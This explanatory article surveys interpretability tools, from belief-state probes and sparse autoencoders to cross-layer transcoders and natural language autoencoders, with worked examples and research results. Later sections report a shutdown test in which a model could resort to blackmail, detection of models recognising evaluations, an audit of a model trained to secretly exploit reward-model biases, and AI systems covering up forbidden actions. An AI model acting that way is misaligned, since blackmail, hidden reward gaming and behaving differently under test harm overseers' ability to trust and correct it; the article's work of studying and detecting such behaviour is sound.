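The next digit has the same probabilities in both rows, but the digit after it does not. A vector that held only the next-token probabilities would lose this difference, but the three numbers for the next step preserve it. These numbers form a belief state, which lists how likely each hidden state of the source is. Because they sum to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

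Shai and others (2024) trained transformers on sources with hidden states like these. According to Ostrow and colleagues, the models learned to represent the ideal belief states in their residual streams, and a linear readout could recover them. Training rewarded only next-token prediction, but predicting well at every position requires tracking the source.

To fit such a readout, a researcher has to know the correct belief state for every sequence in advance. Ostrow and colleagues therefore tried the J-lens, which doesn't need those labels. They trained a two-layer transformer on a source with three independent hidden variables that lasted for different lengths of time on average. The main directions of J matched the three variables, ordered from longest-lasting to shortest, as their theory predicted.

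Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English, so the same check isn't possible there. A simple candidate for such a state is whether the subject is singular or plural. The next word is probably "the" after both "The dog behind" and "The dogs behind", but the verb that comes later depends on the subject's number. A transformer doesn't have to store that number in the vector at every position in between, because an attention head can copy it from the position of "dogs" when the model predicts the verb.

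## Recovering stored properties without labels

A probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label, and the J-lens can only find properties that match a token. To list what a vector contains without choosing the properties in advance, researchers need a method that learns the directions from the activations alone. From 2023, the main such method was the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

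The method assumes that only a few of the model's features are active at any position. If so, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and one can search for the set that lets a few directions closely reproduce each activation.

The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used has two parts. An encoder calculates a strength for every entry in the dictionary from the activation x:

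fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the entry's list of input weights, cᵢ is a constant, and b is a fixed vector subtracted from every activation. The dictionary holds one direction of length one, dᵢ, for each entry, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers together to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second, weighted by λ, penalises large total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero.

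Suppose a stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "plural subject" at (1, 0), "French text" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "inside a quotation" at (−0.6, −0.8). Let b be zero, let each entry's input weights equal its direction, and let every cᵢ be −0.2. For the activation (2, 0.1), the "plural subject" entry gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The other two get −1.32 and −1.48, which the ReLU replaces with zero. The reconstruction is therefore (1.8, 0). With λ = 0.4, it compares as follows with two other ways of splitting the same vector:

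| Plural subject | French text | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.075 | 0.125 | (2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 | 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The exact reconstruction has the highest loss because it uses a second entry to represent a tiny remainder. The split with the lowest loss understates the plural because the loss penalises strength. Later designs avoid this with other sparsity rules. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

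The autoencoder returns directions and strengths without names. To name an entry, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is most active and looks for what they have in common.

Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder simple, about as powerful as an MLP layer, so that it wouldn't find features that the model itself can't access.

They had also tried training language models to be sparse from the start, which would make a second network unnecessary. This failed because training on prediction can favour neurons with mixed meanings even when there is no superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and four situations, A to D, are equally common and each has its own next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires in both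 A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2 = 0.69.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the MLP of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. One rater's median interpretability score, out of 14, was 0 for the model's neurons and 12 for the dictionary's features. When the team replaced the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP provides.

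*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and others, 2024) showed that the method also worked on a large commercial model. The team trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The Golden Gate Bridge direction described in the first section came from this work. Its entry was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. This would be hard to explain if the entry detected only particular words.

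### What the dictionaries miss

In Anthropic's research notes of July 2024, Chris Olah argued that even a dictionary with 13 million features captured only a small fraction of those in the model. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, which is 1.3 billion or more. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter, because researchers can infer that they exist but can't observe them.

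Rare features are hard to find. If a particular coffee shop comes up once in a billion tokens, it will appear about eight times in the 8 billion activations used to train a dictionary. Adding an entry for it would hardly reduce the loss. Olah thought that features below some frequency might be effectively impossible to recover.

The estimate of a hundred times more features assumes a separate direction for each thing the model has learned about. A model could instead represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for cafés, its street and its name, just as a few general-purpose neurons can together retrieve one fact.

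The part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct is easier to measure. Gao and others (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. Bushnaq's estimates for other autoencoders are similar. The missing part could contain rare features, or structures that a list of single directions describes badly, such as the curves that block-sparse methods look for.

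### Splitting and absorption

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one entry responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three entries for base64, one each for letters, digits and ordinary text that had been encoded. This is called feature splitting. It does little harm if the narrower entries are real subdivisions, but we can't infer from the number of entries how many features the model has.

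Absorption is more harmful, because it leaves gaps in entries that look reliable. Chanin and others found it in entries for a word's first letter (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). An entry might respond to most words beginning with "s" but not to "short", because a separate entry specific to "short" already encodes its first letter.

The sparsity penalty favors dictionaries in which a general entry is inactive on inputs that have a more specific entry. Suppose the stream at "dogs" is (1, 1), the sum of "animal" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1). A dictionary with these two entries needs strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. If the "dog" entry is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that entry alone can rebuild the same vector with a strength of 1.41. The second dictionary has a lower loss, but its "animal" entry is inactive on dogs. The entry still responds to otters, if they are too rare to have their own entry.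 Anyone who used it to detect animals would miss some of the most common ones.

A feature can be inactive in passages that involve its concept, and looking only at the passages where it is active can't reveal this. In another of the July 2024 notes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of several concepts, and the team checked how often the matching feature was active in the relevant ones. The features didn't fully match the concepts the team had named them after, and there was some evidence that several features together represented a broad topic.

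One remedy is to train nested dictionaries, in which the first few thousand entries have to reconstruct the activation on their own. A general entry such as "animal" then has to cover dogs too, because the smallest dictionary has no room for a "dog" entry. Bussmann and others (2025) found that these "Matryoshka" autoencoders had much less absorption but reconstructed activations somewhat less accurately.

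### Similar scores from random networks

If the entries reflect what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing should produce worse ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on both versions. For 100 entries from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activated the entry, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated that entry.

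In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Random networks may score so well in this control because they still give a token such as "fence" the same embedding every time, and their layers scramble that embedding in a consistent way. An entry can therefore be active on "fence" and little else. Such an entry is easy to describe, but it reflects the input more than anything the network has computed. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.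 In random models, entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens.

So a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found what the model computes. But the experiment doesn't show that the entries from trained models are artefacts, because the token measure differed between trained and random networks. The random networks serve the same purpose as control tasks do for probes.

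### Features that are active too often

Although the method is meant to find rare features, a typical dictionary also contains entries that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied "dense" entries, those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Google's Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, they removed from the activations all the directions that the dense entries used, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned very few dense entries. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer entries, the new autoencoder learned dense entries again. The dense entries therefore reflect something dense in the activations and don't come from the training procedure alone.

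Many dense entries come in pairs that point in opposite directions. This makes sense because the strengths can't be negative. If a model stores grammatical number on one axis, with 2 for plural and −2 for singular, the autoencoder needs one entry for (1, 0, 0) and another for (−1, 0, 0). One of the two will then be active on most sentences.

Some of the dense entries have clear functions, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, or raising or lowering the scores of tokens that begin with a certain letter. For the letter R, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with it. One pair of entries tracks the uncertainty of the model's next prediction, and removing the pair's direction made the predictions more confident. Much of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the divisor in the normalisation step constant, so the model probably uses the length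 of the vector to control its confidence.

Some dense entries seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with an entry from such a pair moved the model's continuation towards the idea that entry had tracked in that passage. A judge model that saw examples from the same passage found the result unclear in at most about 5% of cases. With examples from other passages, this rose to between 53% and 80%. Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If there is none, the method's final step, which labels every entry, can't give these entries a single correct label.

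### Weak results against simple probes

Even a meaningful dictionary may not be the best tool for a given task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and others, 2025) compared probes trained on dictionary entries with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets. It tested conditions that might favour the dictionary, such as few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests, linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on dictionary entries, especially on kinds of text that differed from the training examples.

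This result isn't very surprising, because an ordinary probe can use everything linearly readable in the vector, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also reply that the comparison gave both methods labels, although sparse autoencoders are meant to work without them. That reply seems fair, but it means that defenders have to show that the method discovers things nobody had thought to label. Cammarata's alternative is to study the model's neurons directly.

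### Which features change behaviour

Dictionaries trained separately on each layer's stream can also duplicate entries. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream, so the dictionaries for layers 10, 11 and 12 may each contain "plural", although the model computed it only once. A cross-layer transcoder, a kind of dictionary that Anthropic introduced in 2025, reduces this duplication. It reconstructs what each MLP adds to the stream instead of the whole stream. Each entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Layer 12 then needs new entries only for the part of its MLP's output that entries from earlier layers can't reconstruct.

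In Anthropic's research notes of May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner used such a dictionary to study which features affect behaviour. For the question "What is the color of grass?", they found two features that were active on "green", raised the scores of similar tokens and came from similar layers. Suppressing one made the model answer "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

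To tell the two features apart, the team looked at the later features that each one influences. They calculated virtual weights between features and adjusted them for how often each pair is active together, since a strong connection to a feature that is never active at the same time has no effect. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including a "say green" feature, while the other was connected to features for the codes that web pages use for colours. Consistent with this, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue.

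To test whether this works more generally, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that changed the answer. On the scale below, 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

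| Information about each feature | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the standard descriptions, the ranking was barely better than guessing. Even the best result is modest, equivalent to an average position of about 2.1 in a group of four, and ten groups is a small sample. But the table shows how little the passages that activate a feature reveal about what it does.

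The same approach helped with a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Several features were related to desperation. One was connected to later features for acting on it, and the others to features for discussing it. Only the first made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

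### Turning an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If V and R stand for these two steps and h is the activation, training minimises

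loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

Nothing in this loss requires readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled tokens even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation. They measured accuracy as the share of variance explained:

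share explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description means what it appears to mean, because the two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. In five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little. For Claude Opus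 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

Editing a description provides a causal test. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors at the line break made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This doesn't prove that the model had planned its rhyme, since a vector built from text about mice might promote "mouse" regardless.

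Another experiment avoids that problem. When a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no number. The behaviour is fragile, however, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

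### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Descriptions were right about the general theme more often than about names or quotations. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training.

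The training objective may explain why the descriptions contain invented details. If a description of "The dogs behind the fence" mentions a Labrador, the reconstructor will probably still produce a vector close to the right one, so training does little to discourage the invention. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstructions more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related statements harmed them more than deleting irrelevant ones. However, these differences were too noisy to identify individual errors.

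Reading the text is enough to check a statement about the text, but not a statement about what the model has inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indirectly tested one such inference, the model's recognition that it is being evaluated. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. In a sample of real coding sessions, this flagged only two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate, and steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered it as expected.

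That is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, but the percentages don't measure how certain the model is. On a blackmail test, the descriptions flagged fewer responses than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens usually didn't include the short stretch where the model discussed the possibility.

### A test of discovery

The same paper includes the kind of test that the defence of sparse autoencoders requires. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in the reward models used to train AI systems. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

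Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes found the cause. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whatever other tools the agents had. These autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

The comparison isn't quite even. The researchers trained both tools on general text without the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained information about the study. It could have included that information in a description even if the activation did not contain it. This may not matter to an auditor, since the clue was correct, but it matters more to anyone who wants to know what a particular vector stores. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described specific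 biases but never the underlying idea. Only an NLA trained just before the middle described that idea.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language, such as Russian, long before the model switched to it, and nobody had to think of "the user is really a Russian speaker" as a property to test for. The descriptions led the team to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

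### The move away from full decomposition

Listing all features and their interactions is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Smith and seven co-authors from Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

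Lindsey's reasons for the change concern the models more than the method, though the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders also help explain it. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch less of what goes wrong. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

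This work needs tools that don't use too much compute, though it doesn't need a full list of features. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, let alone a whole training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that linear probes and sparse autoencoders might still be usable at that scale.
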